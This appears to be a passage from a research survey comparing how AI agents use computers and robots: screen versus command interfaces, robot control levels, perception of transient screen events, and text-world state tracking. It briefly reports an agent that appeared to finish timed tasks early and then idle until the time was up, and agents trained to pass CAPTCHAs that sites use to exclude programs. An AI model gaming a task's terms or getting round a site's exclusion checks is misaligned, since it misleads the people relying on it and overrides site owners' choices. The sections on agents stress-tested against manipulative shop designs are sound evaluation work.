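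Two of the researchers' own experiments suggest that these explanations are too simple. Missing skills were blamed for 93.8% of the command agent's 228 failures, but supplying those skills reduced the total by only 93. Many tasks probably had a second obstacle that appeared only after the first was removed.

For the screen agent, the researchers added step-by-step instructions to 176 tasks, including which menus to open and when to save. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. The right procedure was evidently not enough, because the agent still had to find the right control for each step and keep track of its progress through a long sequence.

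### Implicit defaults

An application's interface often fills in names and settings that its user never thinks about. An agent that uses commands may have to work out these defaults for itself.

One task was to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm to a FreeCAD document and label it "Planet". FreeCAD objects have both an internal name and a visible label. A sphere added through the graphical interface gets the internal name `Sphere`, and changing the label doesn't change that name. The command agent created an object with the internal name `Planet`. Because no object had the internal name `Sphere`, the existence check failed, and so did the checks for type, radius and label.

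This mistake could break a script that refers to `Sphere`. But the instruction didn't include the internal name, and a user might not notice the difference. The check partly measures whether the agent reproduced what the screen would have done. Since many of the tasks began as instructions for screen agents, other checks may favor the screen in similar ways.

Hidden settings cause a related problem. In another task, the agent had to change Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float. The skills didn't cover Audacity's preferences, so the agent chose a plausible setting name, `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`. Audacity actually stores the choice under `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`, as the number 524293. An agent using the preferences window wouldn't need to know the setting's name or the number.

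### Command agents that can write code

The gap is smaller when command agents can write their own code. *OpenComputer* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Bash and Python as well as CLI-Anything's skills. It completed 67.2% of the tasks in an average of 141 seconds, compared with 73.0% in 622 seconds through the screen. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the same model did 24 points worse with commands than through the screen, but the two sets of tasks differ, so free use of code may not fully explain the smaller gap.

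*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks designed for the screen. Using the command line, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit of the results, while the same model scored 78.7% as a screen agent. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9% using the command line, or 68.5% after the audit, while the same model scored 78.0% as a screen agent. The audit covered only the command-line agents, so the true gap is uncertain.

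According to *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), an agent can complete 103 of the 116 phone tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark with commands alone, and the other 13 require the graphical interface. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 80.9% of the 103, or 71.8% of all 116.

### Agents that can use both

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 tasks chosen because they need both interfaces. In one, the agent notices a burst of errors on a web dashboard, edits the server's configuration file and returns to the dashboard to see whether the errors have stopped. In the same harness, the best agent completed 35.1% of the tasks with both interfaces, while no agent completed more than 3.5% with only one. With the screen alone, no agent completed more than 1.8%, partly because the screenshots filled the model's context window before the task ended. These results show that some tasks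 need both interfaces, but not how common such tasks are.

On ordinary desktop tasks, adding commands helps much less. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and then with application commands as well. GPT-5.5 rose from 66.8% to 68.0%, Seed2.1 Pro from 55.7% to 59.0% and Kimi K2.5 from 53.7% to 54.5%. Some of these gains may come from the prompt, which in the second condition also told the agent where to find the input file.

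GPT-5.5's gains and losses partly canceled out. With commands, its score rose from 83.0% to 91.5% on spreadsheets and fell from 53.8% to 42.3% in the image editor GIMP. The spreadsheet result suggests that the command agent in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark was weak on spreadsheets because of its particular setup, not because commands are generally worse for them.

Some models have to learn when to use commands. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave four existing screen agents a shell, and the agents' OSWorld scores fell by 2.5 to 11.5 points. The score of a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. The researchers then trained two versions of this model in closely matched ways, one with the screen alone and one with both interfaces. The version with both scored 53.6% and took 14.0 steps per task, while the screen-only version scored 50.4% and took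 22.1 steps. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, since each version was evaluated only once, but the reduction in steps is substantial.

The trained model used commands for 98.4% of its steps when checking results and 85.8% when editing content. For positioning and layout, it used the mouse and keyboard for 58.4% of its steps. It could also switch methods when one failed. When asked to raise the maximum volume in the video player VLC from 125% to 200%, it searched the preferences for several steps without success, then found and changed the setting in VLC's configuration file.

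### Separating the interface from everything else

Comparisons that show stronger results for mixed agents often change the harness too. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an unrestricted terminal, from which it could also take screenshots and control the mouse. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully completed 25.7% of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 13.9% for the published screen agent. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference almost disappeared (27.6% compared with 27.3%), although the terminal agent cost about a third as much and earned more partial credit. The terminal agent's score fell to 15.5% without its file system for notes and reusable scripts, so part of the terminal's advantage seems to come from letting the agent save its work.

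The harness can matter more than the interface. On WeaveBench, Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same screen controls in two coding harnesses, and it completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 13.2% in Codex. Chen and colleagues found that the format of the actions also matters. After training on the same examples, their model scored 46.0% when a single tool handled both mouse actions and commands, but 38.8% when each had its own tool.

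Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, come closest to isolating the effect of the interface. They gave Gemini Flash models the same inputs and operations, and changed only whether the models used on-screen controls or text calls. Two sets of tasks involved navigating simulated buildings, and two involved marking objects in 3D scans or videos. With on-screen controls, the models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two of the four sets, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the others.

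This fits the result of the skill repair. The interface affects what an agent can do largely through the operations it offers, so the difference can be small when both interfaces offer the same ones. Aggarwal and Welleck could match the operations because they wrote the software themselves. Nobody has yet run an equally close comparison on ordinary office and design programs with a command agent that is free to write code.

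Such a test would use the same model, harness, memory and time limit throughout, and its checks would accept any result that meets the user's request. It would also vary what the agent observes separately from how it acts, because Zhou and colleagues changed both at once. For example, testing an agent that could see FreeCAD's window but had to act through commands would help show whether the mistake with the sphere came from not seeing the default name or from having to supply it.

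## Robot bodies: how directly a model should control movement

A robot acts through actuators, mostly electric motors that turn its joints or close its hands. It observes through encoders that measure the angle of each joint, cameras, and sometimes force sensors in its hands. The Unitree G1, a humanoid used in several of the tests below, has 29 joints, and its software has to adjust them many times a second to keep it upright. Designers disagree about how much of this work a language model should do.

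Some researchers want the language model to choose ready-made skills, such as "pick up the cup", and leave the movement to other software. Others want the model to command movements itself or write code that does. A third group would train a single vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

| Approach | What the model outputs | What produces the movement | How often the model decides | What feedback it receives |
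|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill calls | The name of a skill, or an instruction in words | A programmed routine or a trained controller | Once per skill, so every few seconds or less often | A report of success or failure, a new image |
| Direct movement or code | A position for the hand, or a program | Software that works out the joint angles, or the program itself | Every few seconds, though a program can react much faster | Images, joint and force readings, program output |
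| VLA | Small movements encoded as tokens or numbers | Joint controllers | From a few to dozens of times a second | A new image, often with joint positions |

### Calling a skill

In 2022, Google researchers gave a mobile robot a fixed list of skills and a language model to choose among them. The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step, and a separately trained model estimated how likely it was to succeed from the robot's current position. The system, SayCan, multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest result.

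Suppose someone asks for help with a spill and there is no sponge in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the other model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

SayCan's language model received no report of whether a skill had worked. Inner Monologue, another Google system from 2022, added such reports to the prompt as text, along with descriptions of the scene and answers from people. The model could then retry a failed skill or change its plan.

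In newer systems, the "skill" is often a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google DeepMind (2025) paired a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with a VLA that carries out each step from a plain-language instruction. The reasoning model can also call functions that a developer supplies, so a skill call works much like any other tool call (Byrne and Xia, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, 2025). Many humanoids use this pairing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

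This lets the language model be slow, because the VLA handles the movement in the meantime. But the planner can do only what its skills allow. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it chose predefined motions from text descriptions, but 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the movements from camera images. This is better evidence against fixed motions than against skills in general, since a VLA can adjust its grip to the object.

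### Issuing movements and writing code

A language model rarely sets every joint itself. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-6 Astra looked at camera images and output a position for the robot's hand. Ordinary software then calculated the joint angles needed to put the hand there (inverse kinematics). Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When it had to control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and lasted five seconds.

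A model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program that reads the joint angles and adjusts the motors in a loop without waiting for the model. But the model has to anticipate what might go wrong, because it can't step in until the program returns something.

The functions available to the program also matter. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, an agent that combines several candidate programs into one. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

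General-purpose agents are attractive because they need no training on the particular robot. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that they are good enough for manipulation tasks that depend mainly on planning. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that they may soon be able to operate any physical robot, but acknowledges that they are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established systems.

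### Training one model to see and move

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares the arrival of Google's RT-2 in July 2023 to that of GPT-3. To build RT-2, Google took a model that already handled text and images and trained it to output robot actions as well. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and uses a token for each step. If the hand can move up to 5 centimeters in either direction, a step is about 0.4 millimeters, and step 192 means roughly 2.5 centimeters forward. Other tokens set the hand's rotation and grip. After the robot moves, the camera takes another image and the model outputs the next set of tokens.

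Many later VLAs output a short series of movements at once, so the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next series. During a series, the robot may be acting on an outdated image.

VLAs usually learn from demonstrations. A person remotely guides the robot through the same task, often hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot control to develop much as language models did, with imitation on a huge scale and then reinforcement learning, in this case in simulation. On this view, the way to make robots less clumsy is more and better training in movement, which a general chat model doesn't get.

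### Why the physical world is harder

Parts of the scene are always hidden. A hand covers a cup as it closes around it, and a camera on the robot's head can't see behind a box. What is visible can also mislead. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models steer a real robot dog toward a table. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. (A reflection can also contain the robot's own body, which the model would have to recognize.)

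Contact is even harder to see. An object can start to slip before it visibly moves, and two grips that look the same may press with very different force. But robots don't always need force sensors for delicate work. In *Scientific American*'s *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who set challenge tasks for humanoids said that the company Physical Intelligence had inserted a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone, with models that had learned from more video demonstrations.

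Objects can also move while the model computes. Suppose an object travels along a conveyor at 0.5 meters per second and a model call takes two seconds. By the time the command arrives, the object has moved 0.5 × 2 = 1 meter. A gripper with 4 centimeters of clearance on each side can tolerate a delay of only 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08 seconds, so it would need a new position more than 12 times a second.

The model can instead aim ahead of the object, which works if the object's speed is steady and known. But if the model's speed estimate is 10% off, the gripper still misses by 10 centimeters.

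Stopping at the right moment is a related problem. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model's estimates of when something happens in a video are off by 0.96 seconds on average. For a robot pouring coffee at 50 milliliters per second, that error would mean about 48 milliliters too much or too little.

A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo. A desktop agent can often restore a file from a copy, but a robot can't put spilled coffee back in the pot, and it may break the object it needs for a second attempt. This problem is easy to miss in simulations because researchers can reset them.

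### The same models at different levels of control

Berman and colleagues directly compared levels of control. They gave language models, most of them from Anthropic, a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each small movement, the model received new images and force readings and chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several others completed none.

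The researchers then added MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model did much better with this help, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone because the language models kept overriding good proposals. Mythos Preview overrode proposals more often than was warranted and fell behind two older Claude models.

On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, however, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. This supports having a language model supervise the VLA in unfamiliar situations, though the language model must judge correctly when not to intervene.

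Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator during each model call. Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though several could write a Python program that kept the robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds.

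The models did poorly at direct control partly because they lacked useful measurements. When Mythos Preview controlled the arm directly, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% once it could point a cursor at the gripper camera's image to get an object's name and distance. Depth maps made little difference. A compass reading helped every model that steered the robot dog. A poor score for direct control can therefore result from a missing measurement as much as from a bad choice of how to control the robot.

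### Later models on humanoids and real arms

Those results date from July 2026, and newer models are much better. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models in coding harnesses controlled a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

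GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings, and walking to a goal. The other models also succeeded in every walking episode. In the remaining six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

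The models failed mostly at housework. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth changes shape as the hand lifts it, and a dish has to fit between the prongs of a rack, so the robot has to keep adjusting during contact. The walking and piano tasks require much less of this adjustment.

Models have similarly improved at controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers tests by the robotics company XDOF, which ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

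Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. It also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Whether general or specialized models perform better depends on the task. In RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests, four slightly older general models beat specialized ones at following instructions and understanding space. But 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that all four did worse than a trained controller called Paimon at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring.

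The same tests measured how much the models rely on feedback. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the system put a block in its box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

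### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a factory

The strongest recent result for VLAs comes from industry. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

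A Gemini Robotics-ER model kept track of the overall job while the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands, so the result also supports the argument for using a planner.

The 96% also can't be compared with Astra's 61%, because the 96% comes from a single repeated job and the 61% from ten varied tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long each took or how fast the production line was moving.

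VLAs can also perform unevenly across tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own figures for the previous version, released in July. With one type of robotic hand, that version unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it tied a trash bag 44% of the time.

### Evidence that would favor one approach

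As with screens and commands, a fair test would change only what the language model is allowed to output. It would also use unfamiliar tasks and keep the simulator running while the model decides. If the simulator pauses instead, success shows that the model can choose good movements without showing that it can do so quickly enough.

If a general model that issues its own movements matched a VLA at folding cloth or fitting parts under those conditions, there would be little reason apart from cost to train separate robot models. Toropov's runs with Astra cost about $5 each. The case for VLAs would be stronger if they could follow new instructions through long tasks without a planner. If a general model and a VLA worked better together than either did alone, that would favor skill calls, but so far the evidence is limited to a few tasks, such as the three that MolmoAct couldn't do. The laundry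 task would be a good next test, since every language model failed it and Artificial Analysis has already defined success.

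## Interfaces made for human eyes, ears and timing

Like a robot's surroundings, much of what appears on a computer screen keeps changing while the model computes its next command. Designers of graphical software assume that the user is always watching, can hear, notices how long things take, reacts within a second or two and can steer a pointer precisely. An ordinary screen agent lacks most of these abilities. It typically gets one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and no sound, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026).

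### Everyday events that agents miss

Suppose a message saying "Deleted" appears for two seconds, and the harness takes a screenshot every four seconds. If the message is equally likely to appear at any moment, there is a 50% chance that a screenshot captures it. Even if a screenshot captures an "Undo" button in the message, the button may disappear before the model can click it, because the model can take several seconds to choose an action.

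When a spinner (the turning circle that means "please wait") stops, a person sees it and carries on. A harness usually waits for a fixed time instead, and no fixed time suits every action. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured how long the screen took to settle after each action in OSWorld. The median was 1.2 seconds, but about one action in a hundred took longer than 15.8 seconds. Waiting until the screen stops changing doesn't solve this, because a page can pause halfway through loading and an on-screen clock keeps changing.

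Some icons have explanatory labels that appear only while the pointer rests on them. People often see these labels by accident when they move the pointer to click. If an agent's harness moves the pointer and clicks at once, the label has no time to appear, so the agent has to move the pointer, take a screenshot to read the label, and then click.

Dragging also relies on continuous sight. A person dragging a slider to 40% watches the number and lets go when it reaches 40. An agent usually specifies only the start and end points of the drag, and its next screenshot comes after the release. It can adjust partway only if the harness offers separate actions for pressing, moving and releasing the mouse button.

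A spoken prompt leaves nothing in a screenshot unless the program also shows captions.

### Adding frames, speech and narration

Li and Shi tested whether better observation could help existing models without retraining. Their software, the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), adds three things to the usual screenshot:

- **Extra frames.** The software samples the screen about three times a second. It keeps a frame if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept, up to five per step.
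- **Speech.** When there is sound, a speech recognition program transcribes it. Each clip includes about 3.5 seconds from the previous step, so that sentences aren't cut in half. Beeps and chimes produce no useful text.
- **Narration.** Along with each action, the model writes a short description of what is new. This text stays in the prompt after the harness drops the older images.

The AOI also gives the model a text list of the page's buttons and fields, which the ordinary agents in the comparison lacked.

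DynaCU-Bench is a set of 100 browser tasks in ten groups, including podcasts, meetings, carousels, live dashboards, phone calls and games. Each agent had up to 15 steps per task.

| Model | Ordinary screenshots (%) | AOI (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 69 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 82 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 | 64 | 42 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 55 | 37 |
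| Grok-4-fast-reasoning | 19 | 47 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 18 | 42 | 24 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 25 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 57 | 20 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 34 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 45 | 9 |

The gains range from 9 to 48 points. The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 17 because it leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, whose gain is small enough to be chance. Each score comes from a single run. Claude scored 82%, then 78% and 76% in two repeat runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

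Tasks with sound improved most. With the AOI, Claude completed 9 of the 10 podcast tasks, up from 0, and 9 of the phone tasks, up from 1. In one meeting task, a speaker announced that the launch date had moved to April 28. The ordinary agent waited on the same slide until it ran out of steps, while the agent with a transcript entered the date on its second step.

Performance on games fell from 5 to 2 because the extra processing delayed each action. Across all tasks, Claude needed an average of 4.8 steps instead of 10.7. This halved the cost, although the average task took 46 seconds instead of 41.

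### Counting reviews in a carousel

In one task, the agent has to count the customer reviews that contain the word "excellent". The page has five reviews but shows one at a time, changing it every few seconds, so a single screenshot isn't enough and the agent has to combine what it sees at different moments.

In a run that Li and Shi recorded, Claude's first screenshot showed the second review, by Tom Lee. Claude noted that it didn't contain "excellent" and clicked to move on. The next screenshot showed the fifth review, by Amy Patel, which didn't contain the word either. The third screenshot showed the first review, by Maria Johnson, which began "Excellent customer service!" An extra frame captured between steps showed part of a review by Sarah Robinson. Claude correctly answered "2".

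The notes let Claude use the first two reviews without seeing them again, and the extra frame showed a review that the ordinary screenshots missed. But the published notes include only four of the five reviewers' names, so Claude may have answered before reading every review.

### Which additions helped

Li and Shi added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed to Claude's score. The list of page elements and the new prompt format came first and raised it from 38% to 57%. Extra frames then brought it to 58%, speech to 64% and narration to 82%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from giving the agent better text about the page.

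A control test with 50 static, silent tasks supports the same conclusion. Claude completed 43 with ordinary screenshots and all 50 with the AOI, even though the software captured only seven extra frames in the whole test.

The method of choosing frames hardly mattered. The researchers tried two fixed rates, random selection, a check for changed pixels and a model that compared the content of images, and all five scored between 56% and 58%.

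Narration mattered much more. Claude scored 64% without notes, 74% when it wrote notes but the harness discarded them, and 82% when the harness kept them. This suggests that writing the notes and keeping them both help, but the evidence for keeping them is thin. Five of the eight extra tasks Claude completed when the notes were kept involved short-lived messages, and it had done just as well on those without narration.

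Narration seems to have helped Claude act on what it had heard. On podcasts, meetings and phone calls, Claude completed 9 of 30 tasks without narration and 28 with it. On screencasts, carousels, dashboards and short-lived messages, it completed 37 of 40 without narration and 35 with it. These results also cast doubt on the idea that narration works mainly as visual memory.

### When extra frames do harm

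Gemini 3 Flash completed 57% of the tasks with speech, narration and the element list, but only 45% when it also received the extra frames. Adding the extra frames raised Claude's score by ten points.

To find out why, Li and Shi ran Gemini 3 Flash on 50 visual tasks and varied only the extra images. It completed 24 tasks with no extra images, 18 with the usual frames and 17 with random noise in place of the frames. They conclude that additional images make it harder for this model to locate its targets, whatever the images show. The differences in this smaller test could be due to chance, so the explanation is tentative. A developer would have to test the frames on each model before turning them on.

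### Watching for the right moment

In November 2026, Su and colleagues retested the AOI without its element list on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no sound. It no longer helped. One model scored 37.4% with the AOI and 39.5% with ordinary screenshots, and another scored 34.0% and 34.7%. Su and colleagues used different models from Li and Shi's and were promoting a rival system, but their result fits Li and Shi's breakdown, in which most of the benefit came from sound and text.

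The rival system, NightWatch, changes when the agent looks. A small model checks the screen while the main model reasons, and it can do three things:

- interrupt the main model when an error or a new dialog appears
- cancel a click whose target has changed
- request a new screenshot as soon as the page has settled

In a color-matching game, for example, the main model took 5.8 seconds to produce a click aimed at a cyan square. By then the squares had moved and the click would have landed on an orange one, so NightWatch canceled it.

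NightWatch raised the first model's score from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. It did not change the second model's score. On OSWorld, where little moves by itself, it reduced the first model's time outside model calls by 33%, and the success rate stayed about the same.

Li and Shi's evidence from more realistic material is limited. They tested Claude on 12 tasks based on existing texts and real terminal recordings, and it completed 11 both with and without the AOI. The ordinary agent, which can't hear, completed all nine tasks that involved sound, so those tasks evidently didn't require hearing.

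### Judging how long something took

A person waiting for a download knows roughly how long it has taken. A language model receives tokens, not elapsed time, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains. While generating text, it could in principle estimate the time from the number of tokens and its own speed, but *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that the model has no such measure while it waits for input.

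*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they had taken on each of 23 finished tasks. With the full session available, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07, because the session contained clues such as timestamps. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, so it might estimate that a ten-minute run had taken 54 minutes, or under two minutes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the two GPT models' error came from short science questions.

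In the larger experiment, the researchers asked the agents to work for a set time on 222 tasks, with three different durations for each. All the agents could check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. But in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

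A clock therefore helps only if the model checks it often enough. Swapping the Claude Code and Codex harnesses left most of the gap between Fable and Astra in place, so the gap seems to come mainly from the models.

### Pop-ups and persuasive shops

Some designs exploit people's habits, such as clicking without reading or choosing the first acceptable option. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added nine kinds of manipulative design to 55 live websites, then tested five agents and 29 people. Overall, the agents avoided 62–68% of the traps, and the people avoided 67.5%.

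The way agents observed the page seemed to affect which ads they avoided. Two agents with only screenshots avoided 65.5% of pop-up ads, while three that also received the page's HTML avoided 93–100%. Some pop-ups had a faint close button that appeared clearly in the HTML. With ads disguised as ordinary buttons, the screenshot agents did better, avoiding 83.9% compared with 45–69% for the other three. In some cases, the software had drawn a box around the fake button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

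In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of persuasive design more directly. They built nine imitation marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with one best product. Agents shopped in a neutral version and in a version with eight sales techniques, including sponsored listings, urgent messages and costs that appear late, while the request, products and prices stayed the same. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques.

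Prominence was part of the cause. Before the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results, the agent opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, the agent opened the page every time and bought the product in 48 runs.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the general shopping tasks with sales techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%. But with a catalog of 2,112 products, its success rate fell from 90% in the neutral shop to zero across 50 attempts, because it always stopped on the first of 88 result pages. A harness that made the agent commit to the user's criteria before browsing and check its choice before buying raised the success rate to 80%.

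By contrast, an earlier study, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), found that larger models and models that reasoned longer were easier to manipulate. It tested older models and different tricks, so newer models may have overcome part of the problem. A model that resists one trick may still fall for another. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.1 mostly resisted pop-ups and banners but consistently missed inflated totals at checkout.

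### Tests meant to exclude machines

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, for example by asking visitors to pick out certain pictures. When an agent fails one, the site is working as its owner intended.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) collected CAPTCHAs that were easy for people and hard for models, and noted that benchmark designers usually leave out pages with CAPTCHAs. Guo and colleagues also removed sites whose CAPTCHAs blocked agents. Scores on such benchmarks therefore cover only the part of the web that agents can access, which weakens the claim that an agent using the screen can go wherever a person can.

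Researchers now measure and train agents' ability to pass CAPTCHAs. *HLL* (2026) uses the tests to assess whether agents can stand in for human users, and *CaptchaArena* (2026) provides training data. But an agent that passes a CAPTCHA overrides the site's decision to exclude programs, even if it is acting for a real customer. A developer who wants to respect that decision can have the harness stop and hand the page to the user.

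### Better senses or interfaces for agents

Developers could build interfaces that agents can use without better senses. A website could return all five carousel reviews in one list, keep a log of vanished messages and state in a text field whether a page is still loading. *Interface Quilt* (2026) describes an existing design, the Declarative Model Interface, which gives agents explicit operations for reaching controls, setting their state and reading information.

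Li and Shi mainly object that such interfaces need the website's cooperation, while the AOI works on unmodified pages. A site that uses CAPTCHAs may not want to cooperate. A shop that earns money from sponsored products could also put them first in its list for agents, so a cleaner interface wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that Li and colleagues studied.

Better perception has limits because it doesn't make the model faster. In Su and colleagues' tests, both the ordinary agent and NightWatch failed 21 of the 49 changing tasks in every run. On those tasks, the model took about nine seconds to generate each step, and the message or game it needed often changed before it finished.

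Li and Shi's test of a speech model suggests a useful middle course. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 received the audio directly, along with screenshots, but completed only 2 of 12 tasks involving speech. It recognized the names and figures correctly but couldn't find the right form field. When they gave it the AOI's list of page elements, it completed 11. The harness can read that list from the page's code, so the site's owner doesn't have to build anything new.

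## How well language models track a text world from history alone

A capable model might do better to work out the current state from the transcript whenever it needs to than to keep a belief record, as Gemini 3 Flash's lead over LAMB on ALFWorld suggested. The transcript already contains everything the agent has observed, and a summary can only lose some of it.

Text adventure games are a good test of how well a model tracks a world from history alone. The player types a short command such as `open drawer`, and the game replies with a few sentences about one room or object. The agent has to remember or infer everything else. The game's software stores the true state, so researchers can check the agent's conclusions against it. The agent can't misread a small button or miss a message that disappears, so a wrong belief usually comes from how the model used the history.

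### A key in a drawer

Suppose an agent puts a key in a desk drawer in the study, closes the drawer and steps into the hall. A butler then enters the study, takes the key and comes out. The game reports only that the butler went in and came out.

The agent saw the key go into the drawer. It can infer that the key was still there when the butler entered the study, since nobody else had been in the room, but it doesn't know where the key is now. If butlers in this game take unattended keys one time in five, the agent should give an 80% probability to the drawer and 20% to the butler.

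The agent might read "I put the key in the drawer" and wrongly assume the key is still there, or forget where it put the key and search the whole house. If it later finds the drawer empty, it should conclude that the butler almost certainly has the key, although no message mentioned a theft. The transcript contains only the evidence for this conclusion, so a model that keeps no record has to work it out again every time it matters.

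### Generated games and games written for people

The standard text worlds predate most current agents. TextWorld (2018), designed for training agents by reinforcement learning, generates games of adjustable difficulty, such as finding and cooking a recipe's ingredients in a house with up to 12 rooms. Jericho (2020) lets programs play adventures written for human players, including *Zork I*. ALFWorld (2021) replies "Nothing happens" to every failed command, whatever the reason.

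In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined these with two other collections and tested 34 models on 122 games. Each agent could give up to 100 commands per game and received no advice about how the games work.

| Collection | Games | Average length of a known solution (commands) | Best average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress, a faster version with stricter commands | 16 | 33.1 | 91.8 |
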